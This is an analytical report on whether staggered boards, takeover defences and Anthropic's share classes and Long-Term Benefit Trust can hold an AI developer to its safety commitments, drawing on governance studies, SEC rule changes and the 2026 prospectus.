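This history gives little reason to expect a staggered board to hold a company to a promise. In the late 1990s, no bidder won control of an effective staggered board by election. Yet a decade or so later, the directors of dozens of large companies gave up their staggered boards after a negotiation or an advisory vote. They were protected from sudden removal but still did what their largest investors asked. If the same investors decided that an AI developer's testing rules were too expensive, they could ask the directors to drop its safety framework without replacing any of them. The directors could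 do that faster than they could give up a staggered board, because dropping the framework needs no shareholder vote.

In 2012, 80 per cent voting requirements blocked six amendments to end staggered boards that the boards, the pension funds and nearly all voting shareholders wanted. At the insurer CIGNA, the shareholder vote fell short of 80 per cent, but the staggered terms were in the bylaws, which the directors had the power to change, so they ended the staggering themselves. A supermajority rule for shareholders restrains directors only if they have no other way to make the same change.

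Much therefore depends on who must consent and whose votes keep them in office. The directors in these campaigns owed their seats to the investors who wanted the change. Trustees with their own class of stock, like Anthropic's, do not depend on those investors' votes, so ordinary shareholders could pass an advisory resolution against such a trust every year without putting any trustee's position at risk. But the trustees' consent would protect only what the charter requires them to approve, which does not normally include a safety framework.

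### What happened to companies that gave way

A 2006 paper by Guo and colleagues was the first broad study of companies that chose to end their staggered boards. It covered 188 companies, two-thirds of which had announced the change in 2003 or 2004. On average, the announcement had no significant effect on the share price. But returns around the announcement were 1.82 percentage points higher for companies that moved to annual elections at once than for those that phased the change in.

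Their 2014 paper, on 465 companies that made the change between 2003 and 2010, found an average share price gain of 0.4 per cent over three days. Nearly all of it came from companies under pressure from activist hedge funds, which buy large stakes and push for changes to raise the share price. Nohel reports that 76 per cent of these companies put the whole board up for election within a year. Where the pressure came from advisory proposals, 66 per cent took two or three years, and share prices did not react.

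Companies that ended staggered boards under pressure from hedge funds were significantly more likely than similar companies to be sold within two years. Companies that did so after advisory proposals were no more likely to be sold than similar companies under no pressure. Hedge funds look for companies they can sell, so this does not prove that annual elections caused the sales, and the link largely disappeared during the financial crisis. For an AI developer, the comparison suggests that ending a staggered board need not lead to a sale by itself, and that the danger to a safety policy comes more from the kind of investor asking for the change.

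In 2017, Martijn Cremers and Simone Sepe published a study of the Harvard project's declassifications. They had earlier found that companies lost value after abandoning staggered boards. Bebchuk and Alma Cohen contested the new study's results in a note that May, and Cremers and Sepe replied in June on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, accusing their critics in the title of running from the evidence.

Neither group was neutral by then. Bebchuk had run the campaign whose effects were in question. *The Classified Board Duels* (2017), a memo in The Lipton Archive, supported Cremers and Sepe and was co-written by Martin Lipton, the lawyer who devised the poison pill. The campaign's success also makes its effects hard to measure. In its first year it targeted 89 of the 126 S&P 500 companies with staggered boards, which leaves few large companies that kept them to serve as a comparison. Any gain or loss at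 the targeted companies could easily reflect something else that happened to large companies in the same years.

According to the Lipton memo, Cremers and Sepe wanted the law to make staggered boards nearly mandatory, bar shareholder proposals against them, and require a supermajority before a board could give one up. The supermajority requirement would address the weakness that the Harvard project exploited, because directors could no longer give up a staggered board with an ordinary majority to satisfy their largest investors. It would also create more charters like those of Phillips 66 and Twitter, which could not be changed even when almost every voter agreed.

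### Where staggered boards survive

Staggered boards became rare only among the biggest companies. In 2011, fewer than a third of S&P 500 companies still had one. The share among all public companies was a little under half, down from 60 per cent in 2002.

| Group | Earlier share with a staggered board | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 100 | About 47% (early 2000s) | 10% (2014) |
| S&P 500 | 61% (1999) | 11% (2013) |
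| All public companies | 60% (2002) | Under 50% (2011) |
| Companies going public | 36% (1988) | 82% (1999) |

While investors were voting against staggered boards at established companies, the proportion of newly listed companies that had a staggered board more than doubled. These counts are more than a decade old and come from different samples, so they are better evidence of this pattern than of today's exact shares.

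A company that wants a staggered board has to adopt it before it lists, because its shareholders will almost certainly refuse afterwards. Guo and colleagues cite a count of ten companies that asked shareholders to approve staggered terms in 2000. Insiders held more than 35 per cent of the shares at six of them, and only one of the other four proposals passed. For the same reason, Mondaq (2013) warned boards that a company that gives up its staggered terms will not get them back.

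Before a company lists, by contrast, its founders and early backers control the votes and write the charter. Nohel suggests that companies take advantage of investors' excitement about new shares, citing LinkedIn, Zillow and Pandora. A fund manager who votes against staggered boards on principle may still buy shares in a promising company that has one. New companies are also small enough to be taken over, so they have more use for the defence than an S&P 100 member.

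Other founders rely on shares with extra votes, which the campaigns left alone. Among the 150 Silicon Valley companies in the survey that Mondaq (2014) describes, 7.3 per cent had two classes of stock by then, more than twice the proportion in 2011. Anthropic combines the two methods, with the co-founders' special shares first and a staggered board later. By writing the staggered board into its rules before listing, the company avoids having to ask public shareholders for one, which they would probably reject.

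### Rules that may close the investors' main route

The campaigns depended on Rule 14a-8, a federal rule that the SEC proposed to rescind on 16 September 2026. Rescission would leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' charters and bylaws. The SEC's main argument is that the rule, which dates from 1942, exceeds the commission's legal authority (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026).

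Companies that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal used to ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, a statement that the staff would not object. The SEC stopped judging these requests in November 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026), shareholders submitted 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19 per cent fewer than the year before. Proposals on social questions fell by about a third, while those on governance rose by about 21 per cent. The firm suggests that investors moved to subjects that companies could not easily exclude. Six proponents sued over exclusions, after decades with almost no such cases.

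Rescinding the rule would matter much more. An investor could still raise a proposal at the annual meeting, but unless state law or the company's rules said otherwise, it would have to send its own voting materials to the other shareholders. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains that, even then, a second change would let the company use the votes shareholders had entrusted to it against the proposal, except where a shareholder ticked a box to forbid it. The pension funds behind the Harvard project could perhaps have paid for a few such campaigns, but hardly for 89 in one season.

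The SEC also objects to how investors use the rule. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026), the agency argues that proponents withdraw so many proposals because they submit them in order to bargain. That fairly describes the Harvard project, which settled with more than half of its first targets. Whether this is an abuse depends on one's view of the settlements, and the votes at the companies that refused to settle suggest that most shareholders agreed with the project.

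Comments on the proposal closed on 20 November 2026. A&O Shearman expects a court challenge if the SEC adopts it, and thinks the proposal is unlikely to affect the 2027 season. Delaware's lawyers have begun to prepare a replacement. The Corporation Law Council's *White Paper and Discussion Draft for Revisions to the Delaware Law* (2026), which neither the state bar nor the legislature has approved, would guarantee a place for advisory proposals only at companies worth at least $30 billion. Those worth $100 billion or more would have to accept up to three a year, those worth $50 billion to $100 billion up to two, and the rest one.

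To qualify, an investor would need $250,000 of stock held for a year, or $1 million together with up to nine others. Mayer Brown's *Shareholder Proposals, The Delaware Way* (2026) notes that the first figure is ten times the highest threshold under the federal rule. If too many proposals qualified, those whose backers owned the most stock would be chosen. National Law Review's *Delaware Considers a Path for Shareholder Proposals* (2026) points out that the scheme would not cover binding proposals, such as a change to the bylaws.

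Such a law would protect staggered boards where they are still common. A company worth $20 billion could go public with a staggered board and never have to put a shareholder proposal against it on the ballot, though investors could still vote against the directors up for election each year. An AI developer worth more than $100 billion could still face advisory votes, but its largest shareholders would decide which subjects reached the ballot. A small shareholder who wanted the company to restore an abandoned safety commitment would probably lose out to a pension fund or asset manager with other priorities.

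## Whether protected boards keep promises to outsiders

Unlike shareholders, a company's workers, suppliers, customers and neighbours cannot vote against a board that breaks its word, although many of them rely on promises the company never wrote down. Since the 1980s economists have disputed whether managers who are safe from takeover keep such promises better than other managers.

### The breach-of-trust argument

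A hostile buyer usually pays well above the market price. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argued that much of this premium may come at the expense of people who had dealt with the company on trust. Many economists in the 1980s took the premium as a measure of how much better the buyer would run the company.

Suppose a company has sales of $100 a year. It pays 14 workers $5 each and spends $20 on materials, which leaves a profit of $10 and, at a 10 per cent cost of capital, a market value of $100. If its managers put half the profit every year into projects worth only half what they cost, the company's value falls by 25 per cent. If they overpay the workers by 5 per cent, that costs $3.50 a year and the value falls by 35 per cent. Wages are so much larger than profits that a buyer can gain more from a small pay cut than from ending serious waste.

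Managers may have good reason to pay workers more than they currently produce. A young employee may accept low pay while learning skills that are useful only to one company, expecting a higher wage later. A subcontractor may buy equipment that serves a single oil company, expecting that company not to force down its prices afterwards. No contract can cover everything that might happen over twenty years, so both sides rely on an understanding, which economists call an implicit contract. Once the employee has learned the job or the subcontractor has bought the equipment, the company could profit by breaking that understanding.

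According to the standard theory, managers keep implicit contracts to protect their reputation. They do so only while future dealings that depend on trust are worth more than the gain from a breach, so the restraint disappears if the company no longer needs to be trusted. Shleifer and Summers thought character mattered too. For example, many employers raised pensions after the inflation of the late 1970s, although no contract required it. Shleifer and Summers argued that shareholders deliberately appoint people who feel bound by such promises, often people who have spent 20 or 30 years in the company, and then make them hard to remove.

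A hostile buyer who replaces the managers has made no promises to workers or suppliers, and can keep what the company saves by breaking the old managers' promises. Workers and suppliers who expect this will not rely on the company. On this argument, such implicit contracts work only if the managers who honour them are secure enough to survive a hostile bid, and a staggered board is one way to give them that security.

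### TWA and Youngstown

Shleifer and Summers tested the argument on Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of the airline TWA. They compared the premium he paid, which they estimated at $300 million to $400 million, with what the airline then saved on pay.

| Group at TWA | Employees | Average pay before | What changed | Estimated saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3,000 | $90,000 | Cut of about 30% | About $100 million |
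| Machinists | 9,000 | $38,000 | Cut of 15% | About $50 million |
| Flight attendants | 6,000 | $35,000 | Many replaced by recruits on $18,000, others took cuts | About $60 million |

The pilots' figure looks high, since 30 per cent of their total pay was $81 million, but the overall saving is still roughly $200 million a year. Because TWA was a risky investment, Shleifer and Summers discounted that saving at 25 per cent a year, for a present value of $800 million. In return, the employees received a profit share and a stake in the airline worth a little under $200 million. Their net loss of about $600 million was at least one and a half times the premium.

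Shleifer and Summers acknowledged that TWA does not fit the rest of the theory. Government regulation had shaped the old wages, the previous managers had poor relations with the unions, and they seem to have resisted Icahn to save their own jobs. Shleifer and Summers even suspected that the airline became more efficient. The case is good evidence that workers can pay for a takeover through lower wages, but it does not show that the earlier managers were keeping a promise.

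Their other case concerns people who had no dealings with the company. In 1970 the shipping company Lykes bought the Ohio steelmaker Youngstown Sheet and Tube, and between 1977 and 1979 more than 6,000 of the steelmaker's employees lost their jobs. Bankruptcies in Youngstown rose from 769 in 1977 to 1,948 in 1981. In 1981 the median price of a used home in the area fell by 23 per cent, from $32,400 to $25,000, while prices fell by about 6 per cent across Ohio and rose slightly nationwide. If the homes sold were typical of the area's 148,000 houses, homeowners there lost more than $1 billion.

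Unlike the pay cuts at TWA, the losses in Youngstown brought shareholders no matching gain, so they would not have shown up in the buyer's accounts. It is much harder to tell how much of the damage the takeover caused, because other steel mills in the area were also laying people off and the first of these job losses came seven years after the purchase. Shleifer and Summers blamed the takeover for only some of it. Youngstown shows how badly a company's decision can hurt bystanders, but protected directors facing the same steel market might well have closed the same mills.

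### Were the old managers keeping promises?

The economist Bengt Holmstrom, replying in the same volume, agreed that a rise in share prices can overstate the benefits of a takeover, but he doubted the account of loyal managers. If shareholders can choose trustworthy managers, he argued, they can also dismiss them when loyalty becomes expensive and keep the whole gain instead of sharing it with a bidder. Shleifer and Summers's partial answer was that managers are hard to dismiss from inside the company because they largely control the board and the voting process.

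Holmstrom compared managers to politicians who need the support of several groups. Employees are often organised and shareholders scattered, so a manager who wants a comfortable life gives way to the employees. After years of this, the manager cannot credibly start to bargain hard, whereas a raider arrives with a reputation for toughness. Holmstrom added that managers are capable of breaking trust when it suits them.

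Oliver Williamson, the other commentator, attributed high wages to weak competition. An airline that regulators protect from new rivals can pass its costs on to passengers, so its managers can agree to high wages to avoid conflict with a strong union. Once that protection ends, the airline can no longer afford those wages. On this view, the wage cuts took back a concession that managers had made for their own convenience.

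Holmstrom and Williamson both imply that managers who are secure in their jobs favor people who can cause them trouble. A pilots' union can do that, but most people who might be harmed by an unsafe AI model cannot. If Holmstrom and Williamson are right, protecting an AI developer's directors would help preserve its safety commitments only when the directors, or someone with real power over them, cared about safety.

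The wider damage to trust that Shleifer and Summers feared was also hard to document. They quoted former employees of Trans Union, a company sold in a merger, who said they would never trust a large corporation again. Holmstrom pointed out that the people to ask were workers at companies that might be bought next, since only they could demand higher pay in advance. Shleifer and Summers conceded that this part of their argument had much less empirical support than the part about transfers from workers to shareholders.

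### Takeover defences as a bond

Holmstrom also suggested that companies might write charters that made a takeover as likely or unlikely as they wished. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2015), in *The bonding hypothesis of takeover defenses*, tested a version of this idea on companies going public. Their hypothesis is that a young company uses takeover defences to bond its commitments, much as a builder might post money that a client can claim if the work is left unfinished. A large customer may hesitate to depend on a small supplier if a new owner could change the supplier's strategy. Defences make such a change less likely, so the customer has more reason to commit. WPP's 1989 takeover attempt on the advertising agency Ogilvy raised a similar worry, since Ogilvy's clients included major companies.

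If the hypothesis is right, companies with more to protect should adopt more defences. Johnson and colleagues found that companies with important business relationships did use more defences, and that this use rose with how long the relationships lasted. Companies with more defences were also worth more when they went public. This agrees with Cremers, Litov and Sepe's finding that staggered boards brought larger gains at companies with close ties to customers or partners.

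Better companies might have had both more defences and better customers, so the three economists used facts about a company's location and its law firm at the time of listing. Lawyers tend to reuse the charters they know, so these facts help predict how many defences a company has. These facts are also less likely to affect the company's value directly. The method is imperfect because a promising company may hire a better law firm.

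Even if defences caused the higher value, the finding concerns what customers and investors expected. A customer may sign a long contract because the supplier's board looks secure, but the board may still raise prices a year later. The link with longer relationships is the closest evidence that companies kept their promises, but a company that already has long-standing, valuable customers also has more reason to adopt defences.

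### How the benefit fades with age

In later work, *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses*, Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2021) followed 2,283 companies after they went public between 1997 and 2011. They measured protection with an index that counts six defences, including a staggered board, and value with Tobin's Q.

| Effect of each additional defence | At listing | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
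| On Tobin's Q | +0.283 | −0.173 |
| On the average company's value | +$23.0 million | −$41.5 million |

The relationship between takeover defences and firm value turned negative about four or five years after listing. This happened within individual companies as they aged, so it is not merely a result of which companies survive to be ten years old. Johnson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at staggered boards. They suggest that this explains much of the disagreement over firm value, since defences tend to look useful in samples of young companies and harmful in samples of old ones.

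The reversal has two causes. First, mature companies rely less on a few key customers, so they have less need to reassure their partners. The benefit of protection associated with large customers, durable products and a founder as chief executive declined as companies aged. Second, protection became more expensive to shareholders. Managers typically own less of an older company, so they lose less from their own mistakes. Investors also placed a lower value on older companies' cash, which suggests that they expected managers to waste more of it.

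Companies rarely responded by removing their defences. Each year, 98.7 per cent of companies with defences kept all of them, and 93.3 per cent of the sample never removed any of the six after listing. At that yearly rate, about 88 per cent of companies would still have every defence after ten years. Removals were much more common in the S&P 500 because pension funds and proxy advisers organised a campaign there. Johnson and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Companies gave up defences mainly when keeping them had become costly and shareholders could easily act together.

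### What leaders ask for when they sell

The bonding hypothesis concerns takeovers that defences prevent. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2020) examines what happens to outsiders when directors agree to a sale. More than thirty American states have passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider the interests of employees, communities and other groups when deciding whether to sell the company. Supporters hoped directors would use this freedom, and their power to refuse a bid, to bargain for those groups.

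The three researchers collected by hand a large sample of sale agreements from two decades, all negotiated under such statutes and all with private equity buyers. These firms buy companies to resell them, often after cutting costs, so employees had obvious reasons to want protection. The agreements record what each buyer promised to do. ProMarket's *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargained* (2020) reports that leaders won substantial gains for shareholders and benefits for executives and directors, but made little use of their bargaining power on behalf of anyone else. Bebchuk and colleagues concluded that the statutes "utterly failed" to deliver what their supporters had hoped for.

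This finding weakens the argument of Shleifer and Summers, who cited managers' efforts to negotiate severance pay for employees as a sign of loyalty. Their evidence came from the early 1980s, and the later sample is a more systematic test. Bebchuk had by then campaigned against staggered boards for years, and deciding which clauses protect employees takes some judgement. Still, the terms of an agreement are easier to check than a statistical estimate of firm value.

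The sample favours the critics because it includes only companies that were sold. Directors who cared most about their workers may have refused to sell to private equity. The study would also miss informal assurances to employees, though a new owner would be free to ignore them. It is therefore weak evidence about the most loyal boards, but much stronger evidence about boards that decided to sell, which had both the legal permission and the bargaining position to protect outsiders.

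A buyer whom the directors welcome can treat outsiders as harshly as a hostile one. Shleifer and Summers gave the example of Laurence Tisch, who rescued the broadcaster CBS and then dismissed hundreds of employees. Many of the protected boards that faced hostile bids in the late 1990s eventually agreed to a sale.

An AI developer's directors could make a buyer agree to keep the safety framework as a condition of the sale. Judging by the private equity deals, they would be unlikely to ask unless they were obliged to. Someone would also need the right to enforce the condition after the sale, when the old directors had left and the old shareholders had been paid. Constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider the interests of outsiders, had little effect in the states that passed them. Delaware has no general constituency statute, but it requires directors of public benefit corporations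 to balance shareholders' interests with those of outsiders.

### How far the public resembles a business partner

A safety commitment resembles an implicit contract in one respect, which is that a developer gains by making it and may later gain more by dropping it. The promise may attract staff, customers and the goodwill of governments. But testing that seemed a small burden when the company had no close rivals can become a large one when a competitor is about to release a similar model. Shleifer and Summers' account of why companies are tempted to break promises applies here with little change.

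The threat of losing customers is a weaker check on a company's AI safety commitments than on its promises to business customers, who can buy elsewhere if they feel cheated. Most of the people an AI accident could harm have no purchases to withhold. Suppose dropping a testing rule would earn an imaginary developer $200 million, and customers who disliked the change would take away $60 million of profit a year for two years. The developer would come out $80 million ahead. Now suppose that dropping the rule also adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm to the public, an expected loss of $500 million. That loss would not change the developer's decision unless the victims could sue or a regulator could fine the company.

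Outsiders cannot easily bargain with a company's owners either. Shleifer and Summers give the example of Bartlesville, an Oklahoma town that depended on Phillips Petroleum. Its residents might have been willing to pay a new owner to stay, but each would have been tempted to let the others pay. The people exposed to AI risks are far more numerous and live in many countries, and most don't know which company's decisions affect them. Governments can legislate on their behalf, but legal rules apply regardless of who sits on the board.

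Some outsiders are much more like the customers in the bonding study. Safety researchers may have joined a developer because of its policies, and can leave. A bank that builds its services on one company's model has good reason to care who will control that company in three years. A staggered board might usefully reassure these groups when the developer goes public, and their interests partly overlap with the public's. A bank wants tests for errors that would harm its clients, but it has less reason to insist on tests of whether strangers could use the model to make a weapon, because that damage would fall on others.

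Customers also find out fairly quickly when a supplier breaks its word, because the goods come late or the price goes up. Outsiders can compare two versions of a published safety framework, but they cannot easily tell whether the staff running the tests have half as much time as before. A board could therefore break its promise without changing the written policy. Among the studies here, only the one on sale agreements looked directly at what leaders did for outsiders, and it found that they did very little.

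The breach-of-trust argument also holds only if directors are more attached to the promise than their replacements would be. That may be true at an AI developer whose founders started it out of concern about safety. Such founders would fit Shleifer and Summers' picture of managers chosen for their commitments. But loyal managers can conclude that a promise has become too burdensome, as Anthropic's leaders did with the commitment to pause.

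The finding that defences lose their value with age applies only partly to safety commitments. Johnson and colleagues measured the benefit to shareholders, which shrinks as a company outgrows its dependence on a few partners. The public's interest in a safety commitment need not shrink at the same rate, and may grow if each new model is more capable than the last. The cost to shareholders probably still rises with age, because an AI developer's managers can become complacent like anyone else's. Investors might therefore start pressing for annual elections a few years after listing, when the public may have more reason than before to want the commitment kept.

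## What AI developers have written into their charters

Anthropic's charter delays staggered board terms until most of the co-founders are gone. Until then, two special shares determine who controls the company. One gives the co-founders a majority of the votes on general matters, and the other lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the directors. Most companies do the reverse, adopting a staggered board before they list and coming under pressure to give it up as they mature. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November.

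### Five classes of shares

The first draft of the prospectus left control with the trust alone, and a later draft added the founders' share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describe the resulting classes.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
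|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote a share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

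Anthropic's single Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of the total vote, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that analysed the final prospectus. The charter recalculates the share's weight for every vote. If there are 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share's weight rises to about 12.05 billion. By contrast, many founders hold shares with ten votes each, and their control shrinks when the company issues new stock or they sell some of their own.

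Each of the seven members of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, any four members can therefore direct more than half of the company's general vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot do so alone. If the members fail to reach a majority, the share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, subject to a quorum. Seven members could fall short of a majority only if someone abstained, but six could split evenly. If only three founders remained, two could direct the vote, except on decisions for which the company's rules set a higher threshold.

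The founders also own ordinary shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Amodei owned about 2 per cent of the company, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists almost exactly as many shares for each of the other six. Together the seven own about 14 per cent, which would bring their combined voting power to roughly 57 per cent if they all voted the same way.

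The trust has no say on general matters. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. It does not run the company and cannot dismiss an executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023, for the article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that this would remain true even after the trust had chosen most of the board. But the board appoints the chief executive, so trustees who wanted a new one could choose directors willing to make the change.

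### A majority of seats and a majority of directors

In 2023 the trust chose one director out of five. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the trust's majority on the board to 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps, another director, resigned. By early October the trust had not replaced him.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post of 7 October, describes the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic had amended a few weeks earlier. The certificate provided for seven directors. Common shareholders chose two, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with voting preferred stock chose one, Yasmin Razavi. The trust chose the other four, but Kreps's seat was empty, so only three of the six sitting directors were the trust's. If the board split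 evenly, the chief executive broke the tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

For about five months, the trust's directors could not have blocked a change to the safety framework that the other three directors supported. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the empty seat. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors, founders and the members of the public who rely on the trust cannot punish them for leaving it empty.

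The certificate also gave the trust a right to advance notice of certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. The notice is presumably meant to let the trust act through its directors before a step becomes final, but it does not give the trust a veto. Because it covers transfers of sufficiently capable models, the provision is one of the few in any developer's charter that refers to what a model can do.

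### How the founders' control ends

The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. According to Libnanews, the process for ending it begins when the company has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, the company takes the share back without paying for it. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

Suppose that four of the seven founders have left by the end of 2029 and a fifth leaves on 1 March 2030.

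| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2030 | Two eligible founders remain |
| 30 May 2030 | The 90 days are complete and the 450-day period begins |
| 23 August 2031 | The 450 days are complete and the company takes back the Class F share |
| After that | The board divides into three groups with three-year terms |

The process takes 540 days, or nearly eighteen months. During that time the two remaining founders would apparently still direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote, as long as they agreed. The employees' Class E shares expire along with the Class F share. Both the directors and any buyer waiting for the founders to leave would have ample warning.

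Because the count requires 90 consecutive days, a founder who returned after 80 days would presumably reset it. The founders would keep the share if three of them remained and lose it if only two did, whether or not they had kept their safety commitments.

### What a staggered board adds while the trust remains

If the trust still has its Class T share when the staggering begins, staggered terms will do little to protect control of the company, because ordinary shareholders will elect only the seats that the trust does not fill. If the board still has seven seats and the trust fills four, an investor who won every other seat would hold three, which is not a majority. Winning those three seats would take one meeting with annual elections, or three meetings with staggered terms and one of the seats in each group.

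The delay matters only if the trust loses its power. Seven directors would form groups of three, two and two, so an investor who needed four seats would have to win two elections, which would take a patient challenger between one and two years under Delaware's rules. KSL reports that Anthropic planned for something like this. If a holder who did not share the company's mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. Those provisions require directors to balance several interests, which leaves them wide discretion over a particular test or release rule.

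Staggered terms could even weaken the trust. It reportedly can elect and remove the Class T directors, which suggests that it can dismiss them at will. But under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, including directors elected by a single class. Whether the trust can still dismiss its directors at will after the founders leave therefore depends on the charter's wording. If the charter lets the trust remove them with or without cause, the staggering makes no difference to the trust. If the charter places them in the three groups and is silent about cause, the trust could remove them early only for cause, and would otherwise have to wait for their terms to end and decline to reappoint them.

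With four trust directors spread across three groups, replacing all of them would take three annual meetings. If they voted to drop a testing requirement in June 2032, after that year's May meeting, the trustees could replace one or two of them in May 2033 but could not replace the last until May 2035. The staggered board, meant to deter hostile takeovers, would then protect the directors from the trustees who are supposed to hold them to the mission. A short clause could prevent this, and any developer that combined a trust with a staggered board would need one.

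### Can shareholders override the trust?

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust described it as a "modest experiment." They wrote that a supermajority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe against the trustees' own actions. The required supermajority grows over time, as the company gains experience with the trust and its technology becomes more powerful.

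Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, objected that nobody outside the company could tell how strong this made the trust. His *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown it could do anything they disliked. He then obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. His *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that changing its provisions on the trust required the votes of at least 75 per cent of the board and a large shareholder vote. This reassured him slightly, but he kept his main concern because the separate trust agreement might contain an easier route.

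On a board of seven, the 75 per cent rule requires six votes, so any two of the trust's four directors could block a change. Two other directors, such as the Amodeis, could also block an amendment that strengthened the trust.

In an October 2026 reading of the amended certificate on LessWrong, loops found no clause that would let other shareholders override the trust. The certificate did allow the Class T share to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished. Stein-Perlman had suspected the same. The two disagree little about the certificate, and both leave open what the trust agreement allows.

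| Change | What it takes | Where the rule appears |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the charter's provisions on the trust | 75% of directors and a large shareholder vote | Earlier certificate, read by AI Lab Watch |
| Turn the Class T share into ordinary stock | The trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes | September 2026 certificate, read by loops |
| Amend the trust arrangement without the trustees | A shareholder supermajority that rises over time | The designers' account of 2023 |
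| End the founders' share | Fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, then 450 days, or another event such as the dissolution of Founder LLC | Final prospectus, as reported by Libnanews |

The designers' account is the best evidence that an override existed, since they had worked on the documents and had no obvious reason to invent a weakness. But the certificates came before the listing, and the founders' share has changed whose votes matter. After reading the public prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. The employees' Class E votes are for special matters like this and are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity.

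If thezvi is right, the override has moved from outside investors to insiders. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If the Class F share counted in full towards the supermajority, outside investors would hold at most 49.9 per cent of the votes and could not reach even a simple majority without the founders. The founders would need a third of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, half to reach 75 per cent, and about 70 per cent to reach 85 per cent. They would already have some of those votes through their Class A holdings.

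This protects the trust well against a buyer who wants to abolish it in order to drop the company's safety policies, but less well against the people who already run the company. Two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president, and only the trust can choose a board majority against their wishes. If the founders and employees can end the trust, the trustees must consider how far they can go before the founders respond. Employees might well side with the trust, particularly those who joined Anthropic because of its safety policies. Votes also depend on charitable pledges, so the most influential employees are not simply those with the most to gain from a higher share price.

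### Why Anthropic chose this structure

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as an attempt to adapt the company's governance to the challenges and opportunities it expects from transformative AI. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, and Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, whereas Anthropic's directors answer to shareholders as well as to the mission, whoever appoints them.

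The prospectus describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* adds that they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so they gain less from a higher share price. The company has long warned that AI could fall into the hands of authoritarian governments or other dangerous owners. The founders' votes and the trust's seats would be much harder for such a buyer to overcome than a staggered board.

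UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic warned investors that the structure could obstruct mergers and tender offers. The company also said that its decisions might conflict with shareholders' financial interests in the short, medium or long term. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that its status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to value the shares at a discount. The Legal 500 expects the price to reflect the founders' control, but calls this fair because investors knew the terms before they bought.

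### Objections from both directions

Critics usually complain that bodies like the trust will do too little. Trustees have no financial reason to press the mission, and they deal constantly with founders, investors and employees who would profit from faster growth. thezvi makes a version of this complaint, describing the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October 2026, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI safety, which fits thezvi's description, though experience of running large organisations is useful for checking whether managers keep their promises.

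Other critics worry that guardians may do too much. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* summarises a paper on "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors and who choose their own successors. The paper identifies only one example before the AI companies. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission.

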